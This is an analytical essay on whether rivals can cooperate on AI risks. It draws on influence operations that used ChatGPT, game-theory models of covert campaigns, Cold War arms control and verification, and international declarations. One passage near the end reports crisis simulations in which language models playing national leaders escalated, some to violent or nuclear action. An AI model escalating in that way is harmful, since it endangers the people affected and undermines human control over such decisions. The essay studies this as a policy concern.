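*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaks and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

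The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

The Russian campaign's most visible success began in Peru. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had posed as an education authority there and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Polish news site reported on one of them, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from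 entering the country. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their bosses, and the trick itself relied on impersonating officials, which propagandists could do long before AI.

AI probably helped the Iranians more, because it made their articles sound natural enough for editors to accept. But OpenAI found that both campaigns closely resembled campaigns from before AI. It had reached a similar conclusion about other campaigns in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, the impact of those other campaigns depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on AI-generated content alone.

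These cases and the two experiments suggest that covert influence campaigns now have more trouble reaching people than persuading them. That could change if more people ask chatbots about politics. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

People linked to China's government have attempted manipulation despite the country's stated opposition to it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China.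 However, OpenAI can see only what its own users do, and an American company's reports on foreign accounts are weak evidence of what American agencies do abroad.

### A game of covert influence

A second game with invented numbers shows why understanding these campaigns better may not stop them. Two states each choose whether to run covert influence campaigns against the other. A state gains 10 if it runs one while its rival abstains. A targeted state has a probability *p* of serious damage, such as a stolen election, and loses 100 if that happens. A targeted state that abstained also loses 10, because it gave its rival a one-sided advantage.

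The table gives each state's average result.

| | The other state abstains | The other state uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −100*p* − 10 |
| Use the tool | 10 | −100*p* |

If the rival abstains, using the tool gives 10 and abstaining gives 0. If the rival uses it, using it too means a loss of 100*p*, while abstaining means a loss of 100*p* + 10. Using the tool is better by 10 in both cases, whatever the value of *p*.

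| *p* | Both abstain | Both use the tool | Benefit of using it, whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −50 | 10 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and learning more about the danger does not change that. In the game of racing and restraint, knowledge could make a state hold back because its own racing increased the danger it faced. Here, a state's own campaign does not affect the danger it faces. American and Chinese scientists could publish a joint report showing that *p* was 0.5, and both governments would continue their campaigns even if they believed it.

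The report might even make matters worse, because a state that wants to weaken its rival has more reason to use a tool once it learns how much harm the tool can do. If each state gives weight *k* to the gap between its result and its rival's, the benefit of using the tool rises from 10 to 10 + *k*(20 + 100*p*). With *k* at 0.5, the benefit is 25 when *p* is 0.1 and 30 when *p* is 0.2.

A state would abstain on its own if a campaign did it more harm than good. For example, its own newspapers might repeat the forgery, or its allies might find out and break off a trade deal. Broad principles could help here, since a government that has publicly condemned election interference may suffer more when someone exposes its own. But the harm has to exceed the campaign's benefit of 10, and a government that expects to stay hidden will not worry much about exposure.

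### Restraint over many rounds

Rivals usually face each other for decades, so they can also threaten to retaliate. Suppose the two states play the game every year and begin by abstaining, but if either ever runs a campaign, both run one in every later year. Let δ be the weight a state puts on next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.5, a loss of 10 next year counts as a loss of 5 now, and the same loss in two years counts as 2.5.

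A state that breaks the truce gains 10 this year and then loses 100*p* every year. Those later losses are worth 100*p*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which equals 100*p* · δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if

10 ≤ 100*p* · δ/(1 − δ)

The minimum δ is 1/2 when *p* = 0.1 and 1/3 when *p* = 0.2. Knowing the danger can now help, because a state that expects retaliation to do more damage has a stronger reason not to provoke it.

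Under the same formula, restraint is difficult when campaigns are mostly harmless. If *p* is 0.01, δ must be at least 0.91, so both governments would have to care almost as much about next year as about this one. The weak effect of covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues found is good for voters but could make a truce harder to maintain. This conclusion assumes the attacker still gains 10. If a weaker tool also brought the attacker less, the required δ would rise more slowly or not at all.

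### Knowing whom to blame

The threat of retaliation works only if the victim can tell who attacked it. Let *a* be the probability that the victim correctly identifies the attacker. Restraint now holds if 10 ≤ *a* · 100*p* · δ/(1 − δ).

| Chance of identifying the attacker | Lowest δ at *p* = 0.1 | Lowest δ at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

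If the victim can never identify the attacker, no amount of patience is enough.

The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October show how hard it can be to identify operators, even with access to their requests to ChatGPT. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI found signs that the Russian operators were connected to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but it did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. The Iranian campaign looked like the work of a company for hire, and OpenAI could not identify the company or its client. A government in that position would have to decide whether to punish Iran for something a private business might have done for somebody else.

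The Russians were also careless. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that their use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. More careful operators could spread their work across several companies' models so that no company sees the whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this practice as increasingly common. An intelligence agency could avoid outside companies by running a freely available model on its own computers.

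Victims can also blame the wrong state. The Russian operators took credit for some events they had not caused, so a government that intercepted their reports might have retaliated for attacks that never happened. Under permanent retaliation, one such mistake ends the truce for good. If the chance of a mistake is 5% a year, the truce has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. A shorter punishment would let the two states recover from an error, but would be less of a deterrent to a real attack.

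Rivals can more easily work together against forgeries by outsiders. If a criminal group fakes an order to fire missiles, neither government gains and both could suffer, so each has a reason to help the other recognize the forgery. They would not need to settle their argument about information security first, because an official can confirm whether a military order is genuine without judging anyone's political speech.

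## How arms-control ideas passed between the Cold War rivals

In the 1960s, American strategists came to believe that a defence against nuclear missiles could make nuclear war more likely. Soviet leaders thought this was absurd. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning nationwide missile defences, so the case is a good test of whether one rival can learn about a danger from the other and change its policy as a result.

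The treaty was an example of *arms control*. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two of those strategists, defined this as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for (quoted in Alecsandru, 2020, *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*). It does not require the two sides to become friends or give up their weapons.

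### Why a missile shield could be dangerous

Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 90% of the other's. The victim could still fire back with 100, and fear of those 100 keeps both states from attacking.

A shield that can shoot down 100 warheads makes little difference against a full attack of 1,000, because 900 still get through. But if its owner strikes first and leaves the rival with no more than 100 warheads, the shield can stop the whole retaliation. The shield is therefore most useful to a state that starts a war. In a crisis, the rival may fire its missiles before it loses them.

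The other state can also build more warheads. For 100 to get past the shield, 200 must survive the first strike, so it needs 2,000 in total. It would then have built 1,000 more warheads in response to a shield that stops 100, and in a full attack 1,900 would get past the shield, compared with 1,000 before the shield existed.

Strategists said that a missile shield harmed *crisis stability* by giving both sides a reason to shoot first, and *arms race stability* by giving the other side a reason to build more missiles.

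### How the idea reached Soviet scientists

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced this idea from American experts to the US government, then to the Soviet Union and finally into the treaty. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on experts' theories about how one might start. These experts included physicists who had worked on weapons during the Second World War, and economists and mathematicians at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. The experts belonged to several factions that disagreed about much else. Most senior American officers found the experts' theories odd because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

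Some of the experts gained influence inside the government. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, was staff director of a 1957 study for President Eisenhower and concluded from it that no defence could really protect Americans in an all-out nuclear war. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser. His appointment is an example of the third step in Haas's theory, in which members of an expert network take official posts.

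The idea reached Soviet scientists mainly through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and the private meetings that grew out of them. In January 1964, at a conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defence. According to Frank von Hippel (2013), a physicist who later worked with Soviet scientists on arms control, the two argued that defences would be futile, because fairly simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would start a race between defence and offence. Von Hippel wrote in an earlier article that, in conversations that year, the Americans also proposed a treaty to limit such systems.

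Their arguments had some effect. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Martin, 2022) reviews the evidence, much of it from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him both times credited the change to informal meetings in between.

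Soviet scientists could also read American articles about missile defence, but these dealt with American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why missile defence would be bad for the Soviet Union, and they could raise the subject several times with people who had begun to trust them. The Americans brought the idea with them and set out to persuade the Soviets, and Martin found no sign that the two sides invented it together.

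### From Glassboro to the treaty

In June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union built a missile defence system, the United States would have to build more missiles to get through it. Kosygin angrily rejected the argument, although some Soviet scientists had begun to change their minds about missile defence three years earlier. He saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people, and the Soviet Union was already building a defence system around Moscow.

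A month later Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Communist Party leadership to recommend limits on missile defence. The leadership refused to let him publish his views. Sakharov had never been to a Pugwash conference, so the idea could also spread in other ways.

In June 1968, the Soviet government agreed to talks on both defensive and offensive weapons. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. Soviet negotiators then used much the same argument that Kosygin had rejected. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two countries cut this to one site each in 1974.

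### Cost and fear as another explanation

The Soviet government may have had more practical reasons to sign. The Moscow system was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack, and the United States was planning a more advanced one. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. It gave up only the option of a nationwide defence, which it was unlikely to make work, and in return it stopped the United States from building a better one. The timing of the talks fits this explanation. On 24 June 1968, the US Senate voted to go ahead with an American system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to negotiate.

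*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration, too, used the treaty to pursue several aims.

Some evidence suggests that ideas spread between the rivals. The Soviet scientists changed their views in 1964, before the United States had decided to build a missile shield, so fear of an American lead is unlikely to explain the change. Cost alone does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted a treaty either, because it could have stopped building its own shield without one. It needed a treaty only to stop the American shield. To fear that shield, Soviet leaders must already have accepted half of the American argument, that a rival's defences weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

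The other half of the argument was that your own shield is also dangerous because it provokes your rival. It is much less clear that the Soviets accepted this. Soviet officials used the argument with the Americans in private as well as in public, but Martin points out that they may have adopted American terms only to show that they wanted a deal. The Soviet Union also kept and modernised its Moscow system after the 1972 treaty, while the United States closed its only site in 1976. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. These actions look more like those of a government that had struck a bargain than one that had changed its mind about defences.

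The two explanations also overlap. One reason to give up a nationwide defence was that it would not work. American scientists had been saying this since 1964, but Soviet engineers could have reached the same conclusion from their own tests.

Writers disagree about how much the scientists achieved. *Communicators in the Cold War* credits Pugwash and a related US-Soviet study group with helping to bring about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". Martin thinks it is about equally likely that Soviet leaders had already given up on the technology and would have signed anyway. Little evidence survives of the advice those leaders received, so the more cautious view seems right. The meetings almost certainly changed the minds of some Soviet experts, who may have tipped the leadership towards an agreement that cost and fear had already made attractive.

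Missile defence was also a favourable subject for this kind of persuasion. Once the Soviet leaders understood the argument, they had a selfish reason not to build a shield, because it would lead the Americans to aim more missiles at them. A covert influence campaign does not endanger the state that runs it in the same way.

### Who could reach Soviet leaders

Soviet experts had few ways to influence policy. Scientists needed approval from the Communist Party's leadership even to attend a 1960 Pugwash meeting in Geneva on nuclear tests, according to archive documents cited in *The paradox of state strength* (1995). But a small group at the top made the decisions, and an expert who persuaded them did not also have to win over a parliament or the press.

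Evangelista, who wrote that article, found that scientists and other supporters of disarmament had considerable success in the 1980s, especially on nuclear testing and missile defence. In 1983, President Reagan announced plans for a missile shield, which critics nicknamed Star Wars. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote to their American counterparts, reminded them of what American physicists had first said about such systems in the 1960s, and asked whether they had changed their minds.

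Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, listened to scientists more than most of his predecessors had. One of these scientists, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, helped an American environmental group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986. Sakharov returned to Moscow late that year after almost seven years of internal exile. According to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, he argued publicly that Star Wars would never amount to much, so Gorbachev should stop making nuclear cuts depend on it. The Soviet leadership adopted that position two weeks later. Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser to Gorbachev, was also recommending it that month, so Sakharov may not have caused the change.

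As the Soviet political system opened up after 1989, experts became freer to campaign, but Evangelista found that they also became less able to get their policies adopted. There were more people to persuade, and more of them could block a decision. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, likewise notes that many promising programmes eventually faltered, although observers often blame high-level politics and changing national interests.

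The United States had always had this kind of open system, and supporters of missile defence never stopped arguing for it. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, saying that the country needed protection from terrorists and hostile states. The idea that missile defences are dangerous had spread from the United States to the Soviet Union, but it had since lost support in the United States.

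### A hotline and rules for warships

Rivals can avoid misunderstandings without agreeing on a theory of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Schelling and others had already suggested a direct line between the two capitals, but the governments agreed to one only in June 1963, after they had seen during the crisis why they needed it. This fits Haas's theory, which predicts that leaders turn to experts' ideas after a shock.

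The hotline used a pair of teleprinters because officials thought a phone call would be easier to misunderstand. Each side wrote in its own language. Both encrypted their messages with machines that anyone could buy, so neither had to show the other its secret equipment.

The hotline's first major use came in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship by mistake, and American aircraft took off to help it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt. The hotline could make threats clearer but could not prevent them. On 10 June, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved American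 warships closer.

The two navies also manoeuvred dangerously, with ships and aircraft following each other closely and sometimes pretending to attack. In May 1967, an American destroyer in the Sea of Japan collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow one day before the ABM Treaty. It required captains to keep clear of each other, signal what they were about to do, and not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships.

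The agreement did not define "clear" in metres. The rule might have achieved little by itself, but naval officers from both countries met every year to review each incident. They could complain about a particular captain on a particular day without involving politicians. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings mostly continued even when relations were poor.

The agreement worked because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. It was less useful against deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The American ships were there to assert a right of passage, and the agreement covered only the high seas.

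### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

Unlike a hotline, a limit on weapons gives each side a reason to lie about whether it is complying. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests more powerful than 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. For years they disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was complying.

Seismologists estimated the size of a distant test from the strength of its shock waves. A simple version of their formula is

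m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the measured magnitude, Y is the power in kilotons, and a depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a is about 0.35 higher there. An American who used the Nevada figure would overestimate the size of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 440. But if Soviet scientists had simply told the Americans to use a higher figure, the Americans would have had good reason to suspect a trick.

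In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one explosion at the other's test site. The Americans favoured using a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred earthquake detectors, so the teams used both. Because inspections can reveal too much, they also fitted equipment to stop the cable from picking up secrets about the bomb's design.

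The two governments then agreed on ways to check the 1974 treaty. It came into force in 1990, after the Soviet Union under Gorbachev dropped its objections to thorough verification, according to The Montreal Review's *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good*. The delay meant the treaty's limit on nuclear tests had little practical effect, because the Soviet Union conducted its last test that year and the United States conducted its last in 1992.

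Alecsandru argues that trust often has to come before verification, because negotiators decide how much to reveal based partly on how much they trust the other side. The experiment fits this view, since it took place less than a year after Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. But it also gave both sides measurements they could accept without trusting each other.

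### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, went much further on paper than any of these agreements. It banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it, but it had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

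The Soviet Union soon expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built a network of laboratories and factories called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating as well. Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but without inspections Soviet officials had little reason to believe it.

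Contact between scientists did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme and for a while helped hide it. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found this plausible and helped Soviet doctors present their account in the United States in 1988. He and his colleagues could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

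The Krasnoyarsk radar had been much harder to hide than a germ weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory even from the street. The radar was an enormous building, and American satellites spotted it while it was still under construction.

| Agreement | Could the other side see a violation? | Main benefit of breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes, if nobody replied | None in most crises | Both sides used it, including for threats |
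| Incidents at Sea | Yes, at once | Intimidating the other navy | Fewer serious incidents |
| ABM Treaty | Mostly, by satellite | A better defence | Lasted 30 years, with at least one clear violation |
| Limit on nuclear tests | Only roughly until 1988 | Testing larger bombs | Years of dispute, then joint measurement |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly ever | A secret weapon | Massive Soviet cheating |

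These results suggest that a state's chance of catching a violation mattered more than how ambitious the agreement was. The modest agreements also lasted well, with the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement both still in force twenty years after the ABM Treaty ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*), even though both governments still knew the dangers of nuclear war that had led them to negotiate such limits.

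### How far AI resembles these cases

Hatz reviews the arguments against comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead its development and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI.

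AI most resembles the missile defence case in that leaders must again rely on theories about a disaster that has never happened. Some of these theories are just as surprising. In one model of an AI race that Hatz describes, investing in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner. American researchers have also proposed a counterpart to nuclear deterrence, in which each power would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. But AI experts have not settled on an argument like the simple arithmetic that strategists in the 1960s could use to explain the danger of a missile shield. One author in Hatz's review doubts that the major powers will reach a broad agreement before they share an idea of what "AI stability" means.

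If policy in China is made somewhat as it was in the Soviet Union before 1989, a few scientists with access to the top leaders could matter more than many who attend conferences. In the United States, experts can get a hearing more easily, but they have to persuade many more people, and the next president can undo the resulting policy.

AI looks most like biological weapons in how hard violations are to detect. A hidden training run could take place in an ordinary commercial data centre, much as Biopreparat hid its weapons work behind vaccine production. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test can yet show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. They think it may be too early for arms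 control on AI, but they recommend confidence-building measures, which required less of the rivals than arms control did during the Cold War.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history in a 2019 article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* One is that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did. This gives more hope for restraint by countries that have not yet built a dangerous AI system than by the two leading the AI race.

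Maas also argued that organised groups of experts can get arms control started, as they did with limits on missile defence. However, many leading AI researchers work for companies that profit from the race, whereas the physicists at Pugwash had no commercial stake in missile defence.

The remaining lesson concerns *normal accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the system. Officers checked satellite and radar data, found no sign of missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

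Maas expects many military AI systems to have accidents of this sort, and therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which language models played national leaders in a crisis. In one experiment, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally turned to violent or nuclear action. The officers in 1979 could check a separate source of information, but if an officer's radar data, threat assessment and recommended response all come from the same AI system, requiring a human to approve the launch may do little to prevent a mistake.

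## What broad declarations between rivals led to

The Cold War agreements on missile defences, warships and nuclear tests gave each side specific things to do. Most AI principles are vaguer, so the closest precedents are general declarations about how states should behave. Five of these, adopted between 1963 and 2015, had very different results.

### Outer space, 1963

When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, there were no rules on who could own the Moon or who should pay for damage from a falling rocket. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that would have outlawed spy satellites and allowed only governments to operate in space. The United States used spy satellites to count Soviet missiles, and the American telephone company AT&T was about to launch a communications satellite.

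The Soviets soon had spy satellites too and dropped their objection. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* without a vote. The declaration does not mention spy satellites. The two sides compromised on private companies, which could operate in space only with "authorization and continuing supervision" from their own government. The declaration also ruled out national claims to the Moon or any other part of space, made states liable for damage from their launches, and required them to return stranded astronauts.

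Three years later the superpowers put most of this into the Outer Space Treaty, opened for signature in January 1967. Its preamble cites the 1963 declaration by name. The treaty also turned a separate UN appeal from 1963, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, into a binding rule. An official United Nations history calls the declaration a "significant first step" and lists five treaties that developed its ideas. One of them, from 1972, set out how to claim compensation for damage. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

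This is roughly what Keohane's theory of regimes predicts. Negotiators in 1966 did not have to argue again about private companies or ownership of the Moon, because they had settled both points in 1963.

But the superpowers also had good reasons to want the treaty. Both were trying to reach the Moon, and neither knew who would get there first. Suppose that, without a ban on claiming the Moon, the winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 15. A state with an even chance of winning expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, so it prefers a ban, which is worth 0. A state that is 80% sure of winning expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so it prefers no ban. With these numbers, both states accept a ban only if neither is more than 60% sure of winning. A government confident of winning the AI race likewise has less reason to agree in advance on what the winner may do.

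Orbiting nuclear weapons were also easy to give up, since ground-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a system that would send a warhead into orbit and bring it back down. The US government announced this in November 1967 but did not call it a violation, partly because the warhead would come down before completing an orbit.

The declaration therefore probably made the treaty quicker and easier to write, and common interests led the superpowers to agree to it. Progress stopped when those interests ran out. The last of the five treaties, the Moon Agreement of 1979, would have put the Moon's resources under an international system, and neither superpower joined it.

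### Restraint between the superpowers, 1972

On 29 May 1972, three days after signing the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of twelve principles for relations between their countries. They promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" are inconsistent with good relations (The American Presidency Project, *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"*, 1972).

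Neither leader defined "unilateral advantage". If the Soviet Union sold tanks to Egypt, it might gain influence there while the United States lost it, but it could reply that American sales to Israel had the same effect. The twelfth principle also left earlier obligations to other countries unchanged, and the Soviet Union had signed a friendship treaty with Egypt in 1971.

The two governments wanted different things from the document. The Soviet Union had recently caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons, and its leaders wanted recognition as an equal. In February 1973, Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, treated the principles as a statement of international law (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). The Nixon administration hoped that better relations would give Moscow a reason to hold back in places such as the Middle East. According to *The high point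 of superpower diplomacy* (American Foreign Relations), the Soviets drafted the declaration, the Americans accepted it almost unchanged, and the text "papered over" conflicts between the two countries.

In June 1973 the two governments signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war that cited the Basic Principles as one of its foundations (FAS 1973). A set of principles for arms talks from the same month repeated the phrase about unilateral advantage, again without defining it (United Nations treaty collection).

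Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Soviet leaders had known for several days that war was coming and had flown their advisers' families out of both countries, but they gave Washington no explicit warning. Many Americans thought this broke the promise to prevent dangerous situations. But a clear warning would probably have reached Israel and betrayed a Soviet ally. Both superpowers then flew weapons to their own side. On 24 October, with Israeli forces surrounding an Egyptian army after a ceasefire, Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops, and the United States put its forces worldwide on higher alert.

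After the war, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, negotiated between Israel and its neighbours largely without the Soviets, and Egypt moved towards the American side. Soviet leaders complained repeatedly that the United States was shutting them out. Each government could cite the same sentence to accuse the other of seeking a unilateral advantage.

In *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (1983), the political scientist Alexander George studied the document as an attempt at crisis prevention and drew lessons from its failure. In *US-Soviet Global Rivalry* (1986), he concluded that neither general principles nor general codes of conduct were workable ways to regulate the superpowers' competition. He preferred to work out limits case by case, according to how much each side had at stake in a region. For example, the Soviet Union cared far more about Poland than the United States did, and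 the reverse was true of Mexico, so each could expect the other to be careful in the country where it had less at stake. But in the Middle East, both had important interests and neither had a clear claim to priority.

George did not think this approach would always work. Governments often struggle to define their interests in a place, and may not tell each other in time. Regular talks about particular regions could help, and George suggested ways to improve those the superpowers had begun.

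The declaration seems to have mainly affected how Americans judged Soviet behaviour after the crisis. Supporters of better relations had presented the principles as a kind of charter, so ordinary great-power competition looked like a broken promise. Nixon and Kissinger had to play down the Soviet failure to warn them to protect their own policy. The declaration did not cause the war or the arms deliveries, and both governments would probably have backed their allies without it.

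### Human rights in Europe, 1975

The Soviet Union had wanted a conference on European security since 1954, mainly so that the West would accept the borders and communist governments left by the Second World War. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe on 1 August 1975, gave it only part of this. States promised not to violate each other's borders, but they could still change them peacefully. Western governments also obtained promises on human rights and the freer movement of people and information. The Act confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights".

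The Final Act was not a treaty, and it gave equal weight to a country's right to run its own affairs. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan argues that Soviet leaders took a calculated risk. In *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), where historians discuss his book on the Final Act, he writes that the leaders expected sovereignty to protect them and planned to carry out only the parts of the Act that suited them.

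They also had to deal with the consequences of publicizing the text. World History Commons, a teaching website, notes that the governments of Eastern Europe published it at home. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other activists founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in Andrei Sakharov's apartment, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* says the group aimed to inform the public and the governments that had signed about Soviet violations. Soviet citizens who could not question their own government might get foreign governments to do it for them. The KGB, the Soviet security service, noticed this possibility, and its chief, Andropov, reported that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to have the group's findings raised at the next Helsinki meeting, in Belgrade.

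Similar groups appeared elsewhere, including Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia. American embassies in the region began assigning diplomats to human rights and keeping in touch with independent thinkers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*.

The Soviet government responded with repression. In December 1975 Andropov had told the leadership that the country held 860 political prisoners, that the KGB had given warnings to 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974, and that the arrests would have to continue despite foreign attention. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labour camps and five in exile. By 1985 the CIA judged that the authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

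Even so, the political scientist Thomas (2001) argued in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, though he did not treat it as the only cause. In his account, the Act gave scattered opponents a common platform, changed what Eastern and Western governments argued about, and made one-party rule harder to sustain. He saw this as evidence against realists, who doubt that norms can change a state from within.

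Edward Lucas, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, is much less impressed. By 1984 nearly every prominent dissident was in prison or exile, and some were dead. Lucas thinks food queues, intrusive officials and resentment of Russian rule did more to destroy the system, with added pressure from Reagan and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. In the historians' discussion, Gottfried Niedhart made a related objection to Morgan's account. He argued that the leaders of Romania and East Germany had signed the same text without obviously changing their minds, and that Gorbachev may have acted because the Soviet economy was failing.

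The timing partly supports the sceptics, since dissidents used the Final Act for ten years without forcing the Soviet leadership to give way, and the large changes began only after Gorbachev took over. But Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Act obliged them to stop jamming Western radio, a practice that decades of international rules on radio frequencies had failed to end. He also cited Helsinki principles against conservatives who opposed his reforms. In 1990 a Russian court overturned Orlov's conviction, partly because his letters had criticised officials for breaking international agreements.

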